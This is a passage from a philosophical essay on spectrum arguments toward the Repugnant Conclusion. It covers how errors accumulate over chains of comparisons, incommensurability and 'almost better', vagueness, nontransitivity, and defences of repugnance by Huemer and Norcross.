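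We can find the chance of a faultless chain by taking the steps in order. If we don't know what kind of chain it is, the first step is right with probability 99/100. Getting it right makes it slightly more likely that this is a kind the judge is good at, so the probability for the second step rises to 100/101. For the third it is 101/102, and so on. When we multiply these, almost everything cancels:

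(99/100) × (100/101) × … × ((98 + n)/(99 + n)) = 99/(99 + n)

For ninety steps, this gives 99/189, or 52%. With independent errors and no variation between kinds, it was 40%.

| Steps | Errors independent | Reliability varies as Beta(99, 1) | One principle, right or wrong everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| 90 | 40% | 52% | 99% |
| 200 | 13% | 33% | 99% |
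| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% | 99% |

The average number of errors is the same in every column. In a hundred chains of ninety steps, the judge makes about ninety mistakes. If they are independent, about 60 of the chains contain at least one. If her reliability varies as described, about 48 do, because more of the mistakes fall in chains that already have one. If the steps in each chain are all right or all wrong, depending on the chain's principle, all ninety mistakes are in a single chain and the other 99 have none. The average is the number of errors to expect, but one error is enough to make a chain faulty, so we need to know how many chains the errors are spread over.

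Small differences in how much q varies have large effects. Suppose we have caught the judge in one mistake and look at another step in the same chain. If errors are independent, the chance that this step is also wrong is still 1%. If q follows a Beta(99, 1) distribution, the chance is about 2%. A Beta(9.9, 0.1) distribution has the same average of 99%, but q varies more, so the chance that the second step is wrong is 10%. With that distribution, the probability that all ninety steps are right is about 79%. So anyone testing a moral judge should record which chain each error came from as well as how many errors there were.

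For short chains, Beta(99, 1) makes hardly any difference. A judge who wants at least a 90% chance of a chain with no errors can go 11 steps instead of 10. If she accepts any chance above 50%, the limit rises from 68 steps to 98.

### Principles that fail only far from the settled cases

So far we have assumed either that the principle is right everywhere or wrong everywhere, or that the judge is equally reliable at every step of a given chain. These assumptions are convenient, but they leave out the most worrying possibility, which is that the principle works well near the settled case and fails further out. Similarly, a spring stretches by the same amount for each added weight only until the load becomes too heavy.

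An example from Thomas shows exactly where this happens. He says that one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. Suppose that exactly the first hundred levels of intensity in his series of pleasures count as ecstatic. For the first 99 steps, we can outdo each pleasure with one that is a level less intense but lasts long enough, so a judge could test the principle on all 99 and find nothing wrong. At the hundredth step we can't, because a pleasure at the next level isn't ecstatic, however long it lasts. After that the principle works again, since none of the remaining pleasures is ecstatic and only total intensity matters.

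Something similar could be true between A and Z. Suppose a life with a welfare of at least 20 has room for friendship and worthwhile work, a life below 20 doesn't, and no number of lives below 20 is better than a population of lives above it. Welfare crosses this threshold at step 32, when it falls from 20.4 to 19.4. If the larger population makes up for the small loss in welfare at every other step, a judge who always prefers the larger population is right about 89 of the 90 steps, or 98.9%. That is almost the reliability in the running example, yet her conclusion that Z is better than A is wrong, and it would be wrong every time she went through the sequence.

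Few people would defend a cut-off at exactly 20. But if "better than" is transitive and Z isn't better than A, at least one of the ninety comparisons must be false.

Checking more of the early steps doesn't help us find out whether the principle fails later. Suppose that, before any checks, we give a 90% chance that the principle holds throughout, a 5% chance that it fails at every step, and a 5% chance that it holds for the first ten steps and fails at some point after that. We check the first step against a settled case, and the principle gives the right answer. That rules out failure at every step and raises the chance that the principle holds throughout to 90/95, or about 95%. Checking the other nine steps, or a thousand different comparisons from the same part of the sequence, won't change that figure, because the principle gives the right answers there under both remaining possibilities.

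In the Beta calculation, by contrast, every correct answer raised the probability that the next step would be correct, because we assumed that the next step was the same sort of test as the earlier ones. That assumption is in doubt when the principle may stop applying at some point.

The word "better" is likely to be vague in cases far from ordinary experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1902 definition by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a statement is vague when it is uncertain whether the speaker would have taken it to allow or exclude some possible situation. Peirce attributed this uncertainty to the speaker's unsettled habits of language, so more information about the situation wouldn't remove it. People learned to use "better" about lives and groups they could know something about, so their habits probably haven't settled how it applies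 to 10^80 people.

### Is the long form basic?

Edgington anticipated the two-premise version of the sorites and replied that the long form is basic. In her view, a general statement is more complex than its instances, and we have to understand it through them because they make it true or false. Keefe finds little support for this in Edgington's essay and points out that we don't arrive at the general premise by surveying its instances.

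Edgington and Keefe seem to be talking about different things. Edgington's claim is most plausible as an account of what makes a principle true. If the 32nd comparison fails, the principle connecting A to Z is false, however good our reasons for it were. Keefe's claim is about why we believe the individual steps, and it is hard to dispute as a description of how people reason about the line of men. Someone can accept both claims, because the judge's confidence in most of the comparisons can depend on the principle even though the principle's truth depends on all ninety.

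The error rate depends on how the particular judge works. A court that hears evidence in ninety disputes has ninety chances to notice that something has changed, and Edgington's picture fits it fairly well. In a spectrum argument, people usually look at the first comparison or two, find the larger population better, and accept the rest for the same reason. The first comparisons support the principle, and the other 88 or so rest on that principle. The long form describes poorly how the judge got to Z, but it still correctly lists the places where she could have gone wrong.

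Anyone who calls one form basic must also deal with the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) says that an adequate solution will presumably have to disarm every version of the argument. Edgington can reject the short form, since its general premise has a verity of 0, but she then needs a separate explanation of why that premise appeals to us. Not everyone agrees that the truth of a general statement depends on its instances in the simple way she suggests. The same entry describes Hans Kamp's proposal that each step is true in the context of what the speaker has already accepted, while the general premise is false.

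### The length this view allows

If a single principle covers the whole chain and is either right everywhere or wrong everywhere, adding steps doesn't make an error more likely. A judge who is 99% sure of the principle and wants to be 95% sure that all the steps are right can make the chain as long as she likes. If she wants to be 99.5% sure, she can't take even one step.

Once we allow that the principle might fail further out, the limit depends on how much of the chain someone has been able to check. Suppose people agree about the first m comparisons and the principle gets all of them right. After that, suppose there is a fixed chance h at each step that the principle fails there, given that it has held so far. To keep the chance of a faultless chain above s, we need

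n < m + ln(s) / ln(1 − h)

The checked steps add no risk of error, and the product rule applies to the rest. If people agree about the first ten comparisons, which take welfare from 100 down to about 60, and h is 1%, the judge can go 20 steps with a 90% chance of making no mistake and 78 steps with a chance above 50%. The chance that all ninety steps to Z are right is 45%. If h is 5%, these limits drop to 12 and 23 steps. Further checking of the first ten comparisons would not tell her which value of h is correct.

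## The view that the fault lies in what "better" means along the way

Suppose the judge, who is never careless, compares all ninety pairs of neighbours between A and Z and reports each time that the larger population is better. On this view she can still reach a false conclusion, because some of her reports are not quite true: the larger population is better on nearly every reasonable way of weighing numbers against quality of life, but not on every one. A more radical version of the view accepts all ninety reports but denies that we can infer from them how Z compares with A.

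### The premises

Pummer states the argument from A to Z with three premises:

- **Finite Spectrum:** a finite series of welfare levels leads from a very high one to a very low but positive one, and each is only slightly below the one before.
- **Tradeoffs:** for any number of people at one level, some larger number at the next level down would be better.
- **Transitivity:** if one population is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

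It follows that some enormous population at the bottom level is better than ten billion people at the top. Tradeoffs requires only that some larger number be enough, and that number need not be ten times as large, as it is in the running example. Someone who thinks ten times as many people can't make up for the loss at step 57 has to consider a million times as many, and then a billion. To reject Tradeoffs, she must hold that at some level no increase would be enough.

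### Populations that can't be ranked

Late in his life, Parfit suggested that neighbouring populations in such a sequence may be only "imprecisely equally good". Hájek and Rabinowicz take him to mean that they are *incommensurable*, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Their example is whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly more gifted Bach would have been a greater genius than Einstein, but most of us would be just as unsure how that Bach compared with Einstein.

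A single incommensurable step isn't enough for Z to be worse than A. Suppose only step 40 is incommensurable, and call the population after n steps population n. Then population 39 is better than A, A is better than Z, and Z is better than population 40. By transitivity, population 39 is better than population 40, so the two aren't incommensurable. Hájek and Rabinowicz credit this point to Toby Handfield, who also showed that two such steps are enough.

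Parfit's suggestion blocks the argument but doesn't explain why the argument is so tempting. People hesitate or disagree when they compare Einstein with Bach, but most lean the same way when they compare A with the next population. If these populations are also incommensurable, it is odd that people mistake the change for an improvement and hardly ever for a loss.

### Almost better

Hájek and Rabinowicz explain this by treating incommensurability as a matter of degree. On their account, one thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it. Often there is more than one reasonable way to weigh the considerations, and each gives a permissible ranking. An option is better than another if every permissible ranking places it higher. If nearly all do, it is only almost better, and we can easily miss the difference.

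Unlike "better", "almost better" is not transitive. The explanation comes from Condorcet's voting paradox. Three voters can each rank three options consistently while majorities prefer option 2 to option 1, 3 to 2, and 1 to 3. Hájek and Rabinowicz add a fourth option, which every voter ranks just below option 1.

| Place | First voter | Second voter | Third voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 2 | 1 |
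| Second | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Bottom | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Two of the three voters prefer option 2 to option 1, two prefer 3 to 2, and two prefer 4 to 3. Yet all three prefer option 1 to option 4. Each majority lacks a different voter, so nobody supports all three steps.

To show how reasonable people might arrive at such rankings, they imagine four populations, each larger than the last. The first spends its life listening to Bach, the second to Strauss, the third to the saxophonist Kenny G and the fourth to the local army band. All three voters think that more listeners can make up for slightly worse music, except where music turns into muzak, but they disagree about where that happens. For the first voter only the army band is muzak, for the second Kenny G is too, and for the third so is Strauss.

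### Ninety rankings

The same method works for the 91 populations from A to Z, using ninety rankings that each have a sharp drop at a different step. For example, the ranking with its drop at step 32 has population 31 at the top, followed by 30, 29 and so on down to A. Then come Z, 89, 88 and so on down to 32.

Each step is an improvement in 89 of the 90 rankings (98.9%), the exception being the ranking that has its drop at that step. But every ranking has its drop somewhere before Z, so Z is below A in all 90.

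| Steps from A | Rankings that place this population above A | Share | Chance that all steps are right, if errors were independent at 98.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 9 | 81 | 90% | 90% |
| 45 | 45 | 50% | 60% |
| 89 | 1 | 1.1% | 37% |
| 90 | 0 | 0% | 37% |

This is the worst case that Adams's bound allows. If we treat the share of rankings that reject a claim as its improbability, each of the ninety premises has an improbability of 1/90. Every ranking is transitive, so the argument is valid on each of them, and the improbability of its conclusion is at most 90 × 1/90 = 1. It is exactly 1, since no ranking places Z above A. As in the lottery with ten tickets, no ranking rejects more than one premise, so the improbability after n steps is n/90, and the bound is exact at every earlier point too.

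With 99% support at every step, at least 10% of the rankings must place Z above A. For the rankings to be unanimous against Z, support at each step would have to be a ninth of a percentage point lower than in the running example, a difference nobody would notice.

On this view, it is harder to say how reliable the judge is. The running example assumed that each comparison has a right answer, and here that answer is "almost better". If she reports "better" each time, she is strictly wrong at all ninety steps. We could count her answers as correct because "almost better" is close enough, but she would still be wrong about Z. Weighing more carefully wouldn't help unless she also noticed that some reasonable people would weigh things differently.

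Each step looks as good as it does only because the drops are so widely spread, though they don't have to cover the whole sequence. If they are spread evenly over 30 steps, each of those steps is an improvement under 96.7% of the rankings, and the other sixty are improvements under all of them. If they are spread evenly over two steps, each of the two is an improvement under only 50%. If they all fall at a single step, that step is a loss under every ranking.

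### Vague words and degrees of truth

Thomas defends a similar answer based on vagueness. We can treat the ninety rankings as acceptable ways of making "better" precise. On a theory called supervaluationism, a claim is true if it holds on all of them, false if it holds on none, and indeterminate otherwise. It is then true that some step between A and Z is not an improvement, but this is not true of any particular step.

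Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that their model can be read this way without changing the arithmetic, but they prefer their own reading because they think people may permissibly weigh quality and numbers differently. Hedden leans towards vagueness. We hesitate similarly over which of two ecosystems is more biodiverse, and it would be odd to explain that hesitation by what people ought to prefer.

Thomas uses the relation "outdoes" from his example above to show that vagueness can defeat a spectrum argument. Whether one pleasure outdoes another depends on time spent in ecstasy and on total intensity. The principle that we can always outdo a pleasure with one at the next level down is equivalent to the principle that if one level is ecstatic, so is the next. The spectrum argument is therefore a sorites argument about "ecstatic".

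Larry Temkin, an American philosopher, objects that the two kinds of argument run in opposite directions. A sorites moves from ecstatic pleasures through less and less intense ones to a pleasure that isn't ecstatic, whereas a spectrum argument moves from an option better than the first, through better and better ones, to an option that isn't better than the first. Thomas replies that we should count the ways of making "better" precise that still place the option above the first. That number falls steadily, from 89 to 88 and eventually to 0 in the ninety rankings.

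*Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory* (Knutsson 2021) sets vagueness aside and replaces classical logic with many-valued logic, in which a sentence can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. One example is the claim that enough torture is worse than any amount of mild headache. In classical logic, if "at least as bad as" is transitive and ranks every pair, then somewhere in the series from torture to mild headaches, enough of one harm must be worse than any amount of the next. For instance, enough severe headaches might be worse than any number of moderate ones, which seems implausible. Knutsson finds that in many-valued logic this conclusion follows from several strong forms of transitivity but not from weaker ones. Almost all the strong forms seem intuitively problematic to him, though he thinks a few moderately strong ones might be acceptable.

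How true the conclusion must be depends on the form of transitivity. Suppose each of the ninety steps is true to degree 0.99. Under one form, joining two comparisons gives a result at least as true as the less true of the two, so "Z is better than A" is true to at least 0.99. Under another, the shortfalls add up, so the guaranteed minimum is only 0.10. The ninety rankings follow the second pattern. Population 1 is above A on 89 of them and population 2 is above population 1 on 89, but population 2 is above A on only 88.

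### Hypersensitivity

Pummer thinks we can't simply treat a spectrum argument as another sorites and leave it to people who work on heaps. He grants that the two kinds of argument can have the same structure, but argues that an answer that works for heaps may not work for populations.

Pummer thinks "better than A" is more like "conscious" than like "heap". Once enough grains are removed from a heap, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a heap remains. This isn't deeply puzzling, because "heap" and "not a heap" are two ways of describing the same sand. But when an anaesthetist very gradually puts a patient under, it seems that at each moment the patient either is still conscious or isn't, however hard it is to tell. On this view, whether a population is better than A doesn't just consist in how close its welfare level is to A's, so drawing an arbitrary line wouldn't settle which populations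 are better.

His other objection is that rejecting Tradeoffs leads to *hypersensitivity*, in which a slight difference of one kind makes a radical difference of another. For example, one more mild swear word would make a person deserve hell instead of heaven.

Suppose no number of people with a welfare of 19.4 would be better than 10^41 people with 20.4. A population of 10^47 people with 20.4 is presumably far better than one of 10^41, being a million times larger. But if everyone in it loses a single point of welfare, it is no longer better at all. (This assumes that far more people at the same good level is far better, which not everyone accepts.)

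A point of welfare lost by 10^47 people is arguably not a slight difference. Pummer agrees, and changes the example so that only one person loses a point at a time, while we add as many new people at 19.4 as we like. If every such exchange could be an improvement, we could repeat it for each person in turn, and Tradeoffs would follow by transitivity. So anyone who rejects Tradeoffs but keeps Transitivity must say that at some stage no number of extra worthwhile lives makes up for one person's loss of one point. Saying that it is indeterminate where this happens doesn't help much. Similarly, the claim that ninety-nine of a hundred naturally identical worlds are very good and one isn't good at all would be no easier to accept if it were indeterminate which one wasn't good.

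In the example of the ninety rankings, an outcome may be "not better" only because one of the ninety doesn't place it higher, which is a much smaller change than from heaven to hell. But Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that every ranking that is transitive and leaves no pair unranked must have a threshold, and that no increase in numbers can make up for crossing it. So they still have to count rankings with such thresholds as reasonable.

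The problem gets worse for anyone who thinks that people unaffected by a choice should make no difference to it. Suppose enough lives at 20.4 are better than any number at 19.4. If some number of lives at 19.4 could outweigh a single life at 20.4, we could replace the better lives one at a time until we had outweighed them all. So no number of lives at 19.4 can outweigh even one at 20.4. Thornley argues in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* that views of this kind must accept either such a jump between nearly equal lives or very widespread incommensurability. But he finds that their rivals face an analogous choice. For instance, someone who simply adds up welfare must say that one life just above neutral is better than any number just below it.

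### Where the thresholds would be

Hedden doubts that reasonable rankings look like the ninety above. One reason is that the sequence may have no threshold. If lives in Z are barely worth living because they contain only muzak, something valuable has disappeared on the way from A. But Z could instead contain roller-coaster lives, in which wonderful periods only just outweigh terrible ones. We can get from A to such lives by gradually lengthening the bad periods, without removing any kind of good. One could instead draw the line between great and merely good lives, but Hedden finds it much less intuitive that these differ in kind.

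But there may be more than one threshold. If it is reasonable to divide music into Mozart and muzak, it is presumably also reasonable to put Madonna in a category between them. Suppose the ninety steps can have any combination of thresholds, as long as there is at least one. There are 2^90 − 1 such combinations. A given step has a threshold in 2^89 of them and no threshold in the other 2^89 − 1. A step is a loss if it has a threshold and an improvement if it doesn't, so every step is now a loss under a bare majority of the combinations.

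Hájek and Rabinowicz could reply that their model lets some rankings count for more than others. If the rankings have d lines on average, the average support for a step is 1 − d/90. That is 98.9% for one line and 50% for 45, so keeping support high would require giving nearly all the weight to rankings with very few lines. But they say they choose the weights to fit our judgments about value, so a critic can fairly ask for some other reason to favour rankings with a single line.

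On Hedden's own picture, the populations get better for a while, reach a peak and then get worse until they are below A, and it is vague where the peak lies. Critical-level utilitarianism, which counts only how far each life is above or below some level higher than barely worth living, implies this rise and fall. With a critical level of 20, total value rises until step 31, where welfare is 20.4, and becomes hugely negative at step 32. The other 58 steps make things worse still. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting is transitive when all the voters' rankings have a single peak along the same line, so on Hedden's picture the Condorcet pattern can't arise.

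On this version, a judge who approves every step is plainly wrong at 59 of the 90 steps, far above a 1% error rate. But Hedden doubts that people would approve the late steps. He thinks they approve the early ones, reject the late ones and can't say where they switch, as with a sorites. One could test this by asking people about the 60th comparison alone. Thomas doesn't find the single peak compelling. To him, the options in his own example seem to form a cycle.

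The mountain also has a drawback. If lives below the critical level make a population worse even though they are worth living, adding enough of them is worse than adding one person whose life is not worth living. Hedden is willing to consider accepting this because the same picture fits other cases. If we repeatedly trade a little of a metal's resistance to pulling for a great deal of resistance to crushing, the metal gets stronger at first but ends up so weak that a slight tug would break it.

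### A sequence with harder steps to deny

"Almost better" is plausible for steps that involve a real loss for the sake of greater numbers. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, replace these with steps that are harder to doubt. Their sequence resembles Parfit's argument through A+ and B, except that the first step raises the original group's welfare as well as adding other people with lives worth living. They call the claim that this is an improvement *Dominance Addition*. The second step makes everyone equal, at a level above that of the added people but below the level in A. Under their principle of *Inequality Aversion*, this is an improvement if the worse-off group is large enough. Repeating the two steps leads to Z.

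Arrhenius and Stefánsson think the best way to resist is to say that the first kind of step is only almost better, because some permissible ranking objects strongly to the inequality. They then argue that this leads to trouble in a simpler case. We can give it numbers:

- A′ has 100 people with a welfare of 50.
- A′+ has 100 people with 60 and 100 with 90.
- B′ has 200 people with 55.

If inequality can make A′+ merely almost better than A′, it should do so here. B′ is surely at least as good as A′, since it has more people, all of them are better off, and it has no inequality. If A′+ were better than B′, it would therefore also be better than A′, which we have just denied. So A′+ isn't better than B′, although both have 200 people and everyone in A′+ is better off than anyone in B′. This violates the weak Pareto principle that a population is better than another of the same size if everyone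 in it is better off.

A defender could say that A+ does badly in the ranking because not everyone in it has a fantastic life, and not because of inequality. That avoids the trouble with A′, where nobody's life needs to be fantastic. Arrhenius and Stefánsson find it odd to allow this reason while forbidding an objection to inequality, since equality is a much more widely recognised value. I think "almost better" remains a good account of the original sequence, but a less convincing reason for rejecting Z once the steps no longer require anyone to give anything up for greater numbers.

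They also ask what someone should do when one option is only almost better than another. If all but one of the permissible rankings favour an option, it seems reasonable to choose it. A person who does this ninety times moves from A to Z, which every ranking places below A. To avoid that, she has to consider more than the two options she is comparing at each step.

### Giving up transitivity

Temkin and another American philosopher, Stuart Rachels, accept that every population is better than the one before and that Z is worse than A. They conclude that "better than" is not transitive. Hájek and Rabinowicz explain why Temkin thinks this is possible. If each population had a value of its own, comparing two of them would be like comparing two heights, and transitivity would follow. But our judgment may depend on which two populations we compare. Quality of life is nearly the same in neighbouring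 populations, so the difference in numbers can determine which is better, but the loss in quality from A to Z may matter more than any increase in numbers.

This view's advantage over the other answers is that it lets us keep all our intuitions about the cases, including our approval of the steps and our verdict on Z. The only intuition we have to give up is about the logic of "better".

That is a large exception, because many philosophers think that any relation of being "more" something is transitive as a matter of meaning. It also raises practical worries. Someone who prefers each population to the one before, and A to Z, would pay a pound for each of the ninety exchanges and another to swap Z for A, leaving her back where she started and £91 poorer. Thomas says that, to many people, abandoning transitivity seems to leave ethics and practical reasoning in disarray.

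This view doesn't get rid of thresholds either. Pummer gives a version of the argument that doesn't use Transitivity. It assumes that some population at A's own welfare level is better than A, which is hard to deny because the population can be larger than A. It also assumes that if some population at one level is better than A, so is some population at the next level down. The Repugnant Conclusion still follows. Temkin and Rachels must therefore say that at some level a large enough population is better than A, but at the next level down no population is.

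If they are right, even perfect steps don't support the conclusion, and "better than" works like "beats at tennis" in Edgington's example.

### The length this view allows

Suppose "better" means higher on every permissible ranking. If the rankings all place each population in a chain above the one before it, the last population is better than A, however long the chain is. But after the first step on which the rankings disagree, we can no longer conclude from the steps alone that the next population is better than A.

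A judge may settle for a large share of the rankings instead. If a share e of them rejects each step and these failures never overlap, the share that places the latest population above A stays above s as long as

n < (1 − s) / e

In the ninety rankings, e is 1/90, so a chain can stay above 90% for 8 steps and above 50% for 44. Independent errors at the same rate would allow 9 and 62 steps. If all the rankings instead approve the first 30 steps and their drops are spread evenly over the other 60, the limits rise to 35 and 59, but only the first 30 populations after A are strictly better than A.

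On Hedden's view, the limit depends on where the peak could be. If the critical level is vague between 10 and 30, every population up to step 23 is better than A and every one from step 45 on is worse. For the populations in between, it is indeterminate whether they are better or worse than A.

Without transitivity, the tolerated length of a chain is one step. Even a judge who was certain of all ninety comparisons would still have to compare Z with A directly, and her only judgment about that pair is her endpoint verdict.

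## The view that a good chain should overturn the verdict on its last case

If the judge relied only on her verdict about the endpoint, she would say that Z is worse than A. On this view, she should trust that verdict less than she trusts the steps, because it is a reaction to 10^100 people, and nobody can picture that many. If the steps are good enough, she should accept the chain's conclusion, however wrong it feels.

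### The Repugnant Conclusion in two steps

The American philosopher Michael Huemer defends the Repugnant Conclusion without going through ninety populations. The main argument of Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, needs only two comparisons between three worlds:

| World | People and welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 1 million at 100 | 100 million |
| Mixed | the same 1 million at 101, and 99 million new people at 1 | 200 million |
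| Equal | the same 100 million people as in the mixed world, all at 3 | 300 million |

Huemer argues that the mixed world is better than the happy one because everyone who would exist in either has a selfish reason to prefer it. The original million each gain a point, and the others have lives worth living that they would otherwise not have had. Anyone who thinks the interests of possible people don't count should still agree, since the original million are better off. The equal world is better than the mixed one because the same people have a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. Only someone who thinks equality makes things worse could deny this, and almost nobody thinks that. By transitivity, the equal world, with a hundred million people at 3, is better than the happy one, with a million at 100.

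Huemer also argues for transitivity. Suppose w is better than x, x than y, y than z, and z than w, and the four things are unrelated. Then w and y together are better than x and z together, because w is better than x and y is better than z. But x and z together are also better than w and y together, because x is better than y and z is better than w. Each pair would be better than the other, which is impossible. Someone who agrees with Temkin that the value of a thing depends on what we compare it with can still reject the rule for combining the pairs, but they would be giving up another plausible claim.

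The theories that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion also have implausible implications. If we should maximize average welfare, it can be better to add one slightly unhappy person than a crowd of slightly happy ones, because the crowd lowers the average more. If each new life is worth less as the population grows, the case for having a child today depends partly on how many ancient Egyptians there were. Critical-level views imply that enough lives barely worth living would be worse than any world full of tormented people. Huemer prefers adding up total welfare. He doesn't think this means we should aim for Z, because in practice overcrowding would reduce total welfare long before the population reached that size.

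### Headaches and deaths

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends a similar conclusion about harms, that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one person's early death. Enough headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, since otherwise one person's sprain would be worse than headaches for billions of people. Enough sprains are worse than a broken ankle, and so on up to severe mutilations, enough of which are worse than one death. To stop the argument, we have to say that at some point a single harm is worse than any number of slightly smaller ones. If we say this about death, we have to accept that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

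Norcross says that enough instances of any harm short of the worst can outweigh some greater harm. That doesn't guarantee that we ever reach death, because the increases in harm could keep shrinking. If each new harm closes half the remaining distance to death, no finite number of steps will get there. The argument also needs a finite series of small steps from one end to the other, which Pummer's Finite Spectrum premise supplies.

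Norcross then tries to make the conclusion easier to accept. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives but make travel less convenient, and few people think it is wrong not to impose one. He finds no moral difference between this and killing someone to prevent headaches, even though without the limit we merely let road users die. To argue that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't separate the two cases, he imagines a man who is carrying the only cure for a town's headaches and passes a drowning baby on his way to the train, which he will miss if he stops. Leaving the baby would only be letting it die, but it seems just as wrong as killing someone.

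Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, calls the comparison with speed limits dubious and argues that the main argument depends on a false assumption. One difference is that fast roads expose a great many people to a small risk, and many of those people also benefit from the roads. Norcross replies that some victims, such as pedestrians, may not have benefited at all.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses risk to build a much shorter argument, with two steps and no more people than live in a big city. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since we would expect five deaths from the risk. It also seems better for five million people to run that risk than for each of them to have a day-long headache. People take small risks of this kind when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. So one death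 is better than five million day-long headaches.

### How far to trust the endpoint verdict

Huemer thinks four things distort our reaction to a world like Z. We imagine living there ourselves, and would rather live in A. We can't tell very large numbers apart. We underestimate what small quantities add up to. And we find it hard to picture a life that is only just worth living, so we may imagine one that isn't.

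For the third, Huemer cites an experiment by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978). People were more willing to wear seat belts when told the risk of injury over a lifetime of driving than when told the risk per trip. A risk of one in 100,000 per trip, for example, comes to about 33% over 40,000 trips. His other example is a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times. He expects most people to guess that it would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick.

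Both examples involve quantities we already know add up. Whether the value of lives adds up the same way is part of the dispute, so the evidence gives us a reason to ignore the verdict on the last case but doesn't show that it is false.

Distrust of intuitions about large numbers also counts against some of the steps. John Broome, a British philosopher who shares Huemer's distrust, thinks no one can intuitively grasp tens of billions of people, and the sequence from A to Z reaches a hundred billion at its first step. At step 80, the judge is comparing 10^89 people with 10^90. If she went by intuition, the two populations would seem equally large and the second worse off, so she would reject the step. If she approves it, she is probably relying on the principle that ten times as many people make up for a 5% loss. Huemer's two comparisons are safer because neither depends on how impressive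 a large number feels.

Norcross applies the same suspicion to Temkin's version of the series of pains, which starts with two years of torture, doubles the duration at each step and ends with a mild hangnail that lasts more than 32 million years. Most people would choose the hangnail. But two years out of 32 million is proportional to 2.6 minutes out of an eighty-year life. Spread out as ten seconds every five years, that much torture wouldn't seem worse to Norcross than a lifelong hangnail. This shows how much the verdict depends on the length of life we have in mind, although the torture lasts two years however long the life is.

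Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, accepts that we can't imagine very large numbers and tries to make an argument that doesn't require us to. He compares two years of torture for one person with hangnail pains that last a minute each. Four years' worth of these pains, about two million of them, seems less bad than the torture. So do 8 years' worth, 16, and so on up to 128, and many people are as confident about 128 years' worth as about four. Pummer argues that if some larger number would change their minds, their confidence should already have begun to fall. He concludes that they would still think the torture worse even if they could imagine any number of hangnail pains.

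But 128 years may be too early to tell. If it takes a billion years of hangnails to outweigh the torture, 128 years is only about a ten-millionth of the time needed. Similarly, the sheet of paper in Huemer's example is only about an eighth of an inch thick after seven folds, and nothing about it suggests that more folds would make it 18 million miles thick.

In a second comparison of Pummer's, ten thousand hangnail pains may well seem worse than one second of torture. If so, 20,000 should seem worse than two seconds, and so on at the same rate. But many people lose confidence once the torture lasts for minutes or hours. At this rate, an hour of torture corresponds to 36 million hangnail pains, or about 68 years' worth, which is within the range Pummer thinks we can imagine. So people resist adding up the pains even when the numbers are manageable, and difficulty with larger numbers can't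 fully explain their resistance.

Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, considers further evidence that people respond weakly to numbers. The evidence comes from surveys of what people would pay to protect something, their reactions to more or fewer deaths, the limits of the brain's number systems, and the finding that a single victim moves us more than a group. He argues that none of this gives us enough reason to distrust our intuitions about the Repugnant Conclusion.

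### Adjusting the steps and the verdict to each other

Even Huemer allows that we can sometimes reject an argument without knowing what is wrong with it. Zeno's paradoxes seem to prove that nothing moves, and people were right to keep believing in motion before anyone could find the mistake. A judge who is confident that Z is worse than A can likewise conclude that one of her steps is false, even if she doesn't know which one.

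Most moral philosophers would let us use a principle to correct a verdict about a case, or use the verdict as a counterexample to the principle. The usual name for this method is *reflective equilibrium*, a term from the American philosopher John Rawls. We start with our judgments about cases and the principles that seem to explain them. When they conflict, we revise whichever we have less reason to believe, and continue until they fit together.

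The method doesn't determine which side of a conflict to revise. Huemer suggests that an intuition is a good candidate for revision if it conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions, a known kind of bias could explain it, several independent arguments count against it, nothing else supports it, and the opposite view has a simple explanation. If only the first condition holds, he thinks reasonable people can disagree about what to give up. He believes the intuition that Z is worse than A meets all five.

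The claim about independent arguments is the most doubtful. Besides the argument above, Huemer gives three others:

- We would think it offensive to tell a couple that it would have been better if their happy daughter had never been born, even if she made them slightly worse off. So new lives can make up for small losses to existing people.
- Ten minutes at a welfare of 10 are at least as good as five minutes at 20, and it doesn't matter whether one person has both halves of a benefit or two people have one each. So doubling the population makes up for halving its welfare.
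- Worthwhile lives are good, and more of a good thing is better.

If each of the four arguments independently had a 60% chance of being sound, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was. But a critical-level theorist rejects all four for the same reason, that a life can be worth living and still make the world worse. If all four arguments assume that this claim is false, and we are 60% sure that it is, the chance that at least one is sound is no higher than 60%.

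People who add up welfare don't accept every small step either. Thornley points out that they too draw a sharp line between nearly equal lives, at zero. They can reply that zero is a natural place to stop and less arbitrary than 20, but they can't say that small differences never matter this much.

### What coherence requires

Probability theory limits how confident the judge can be in both the steps and the endpoint verdict. If she treats transitivity as certain and is 99% sure of each step, then by Adams's bound her confidence that the conclusion is false can be no higher than the sum of her doubts about the premises. That limit is 90% for ninety steps, 10% for ten and 2% for two.

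| Argument, each premise at 99% | Most she can believe the conclusion false | Doubt about each premise if she learns that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 comparisons | 2% | 50% |
| 10 comparisons | 10% | 10% |
| 90 comparisons | 90% | 1.7% |
| 1 general premise | 1% | 100% |

In the last column, we assume that errors are independent and that she then learns for certain that the conclusion is false. At least one premise must be wrong, so the chance that any particular one is wrong rises from 1% to 1% divided by the chance of at least one error. With ninety steps, it rises only to about 1.7%, so she can reject the conclusion and still be over 98% sure of each comparison she made. With two steps, her confidence in each falls to about 50%, and she will want to know why either of them is false.

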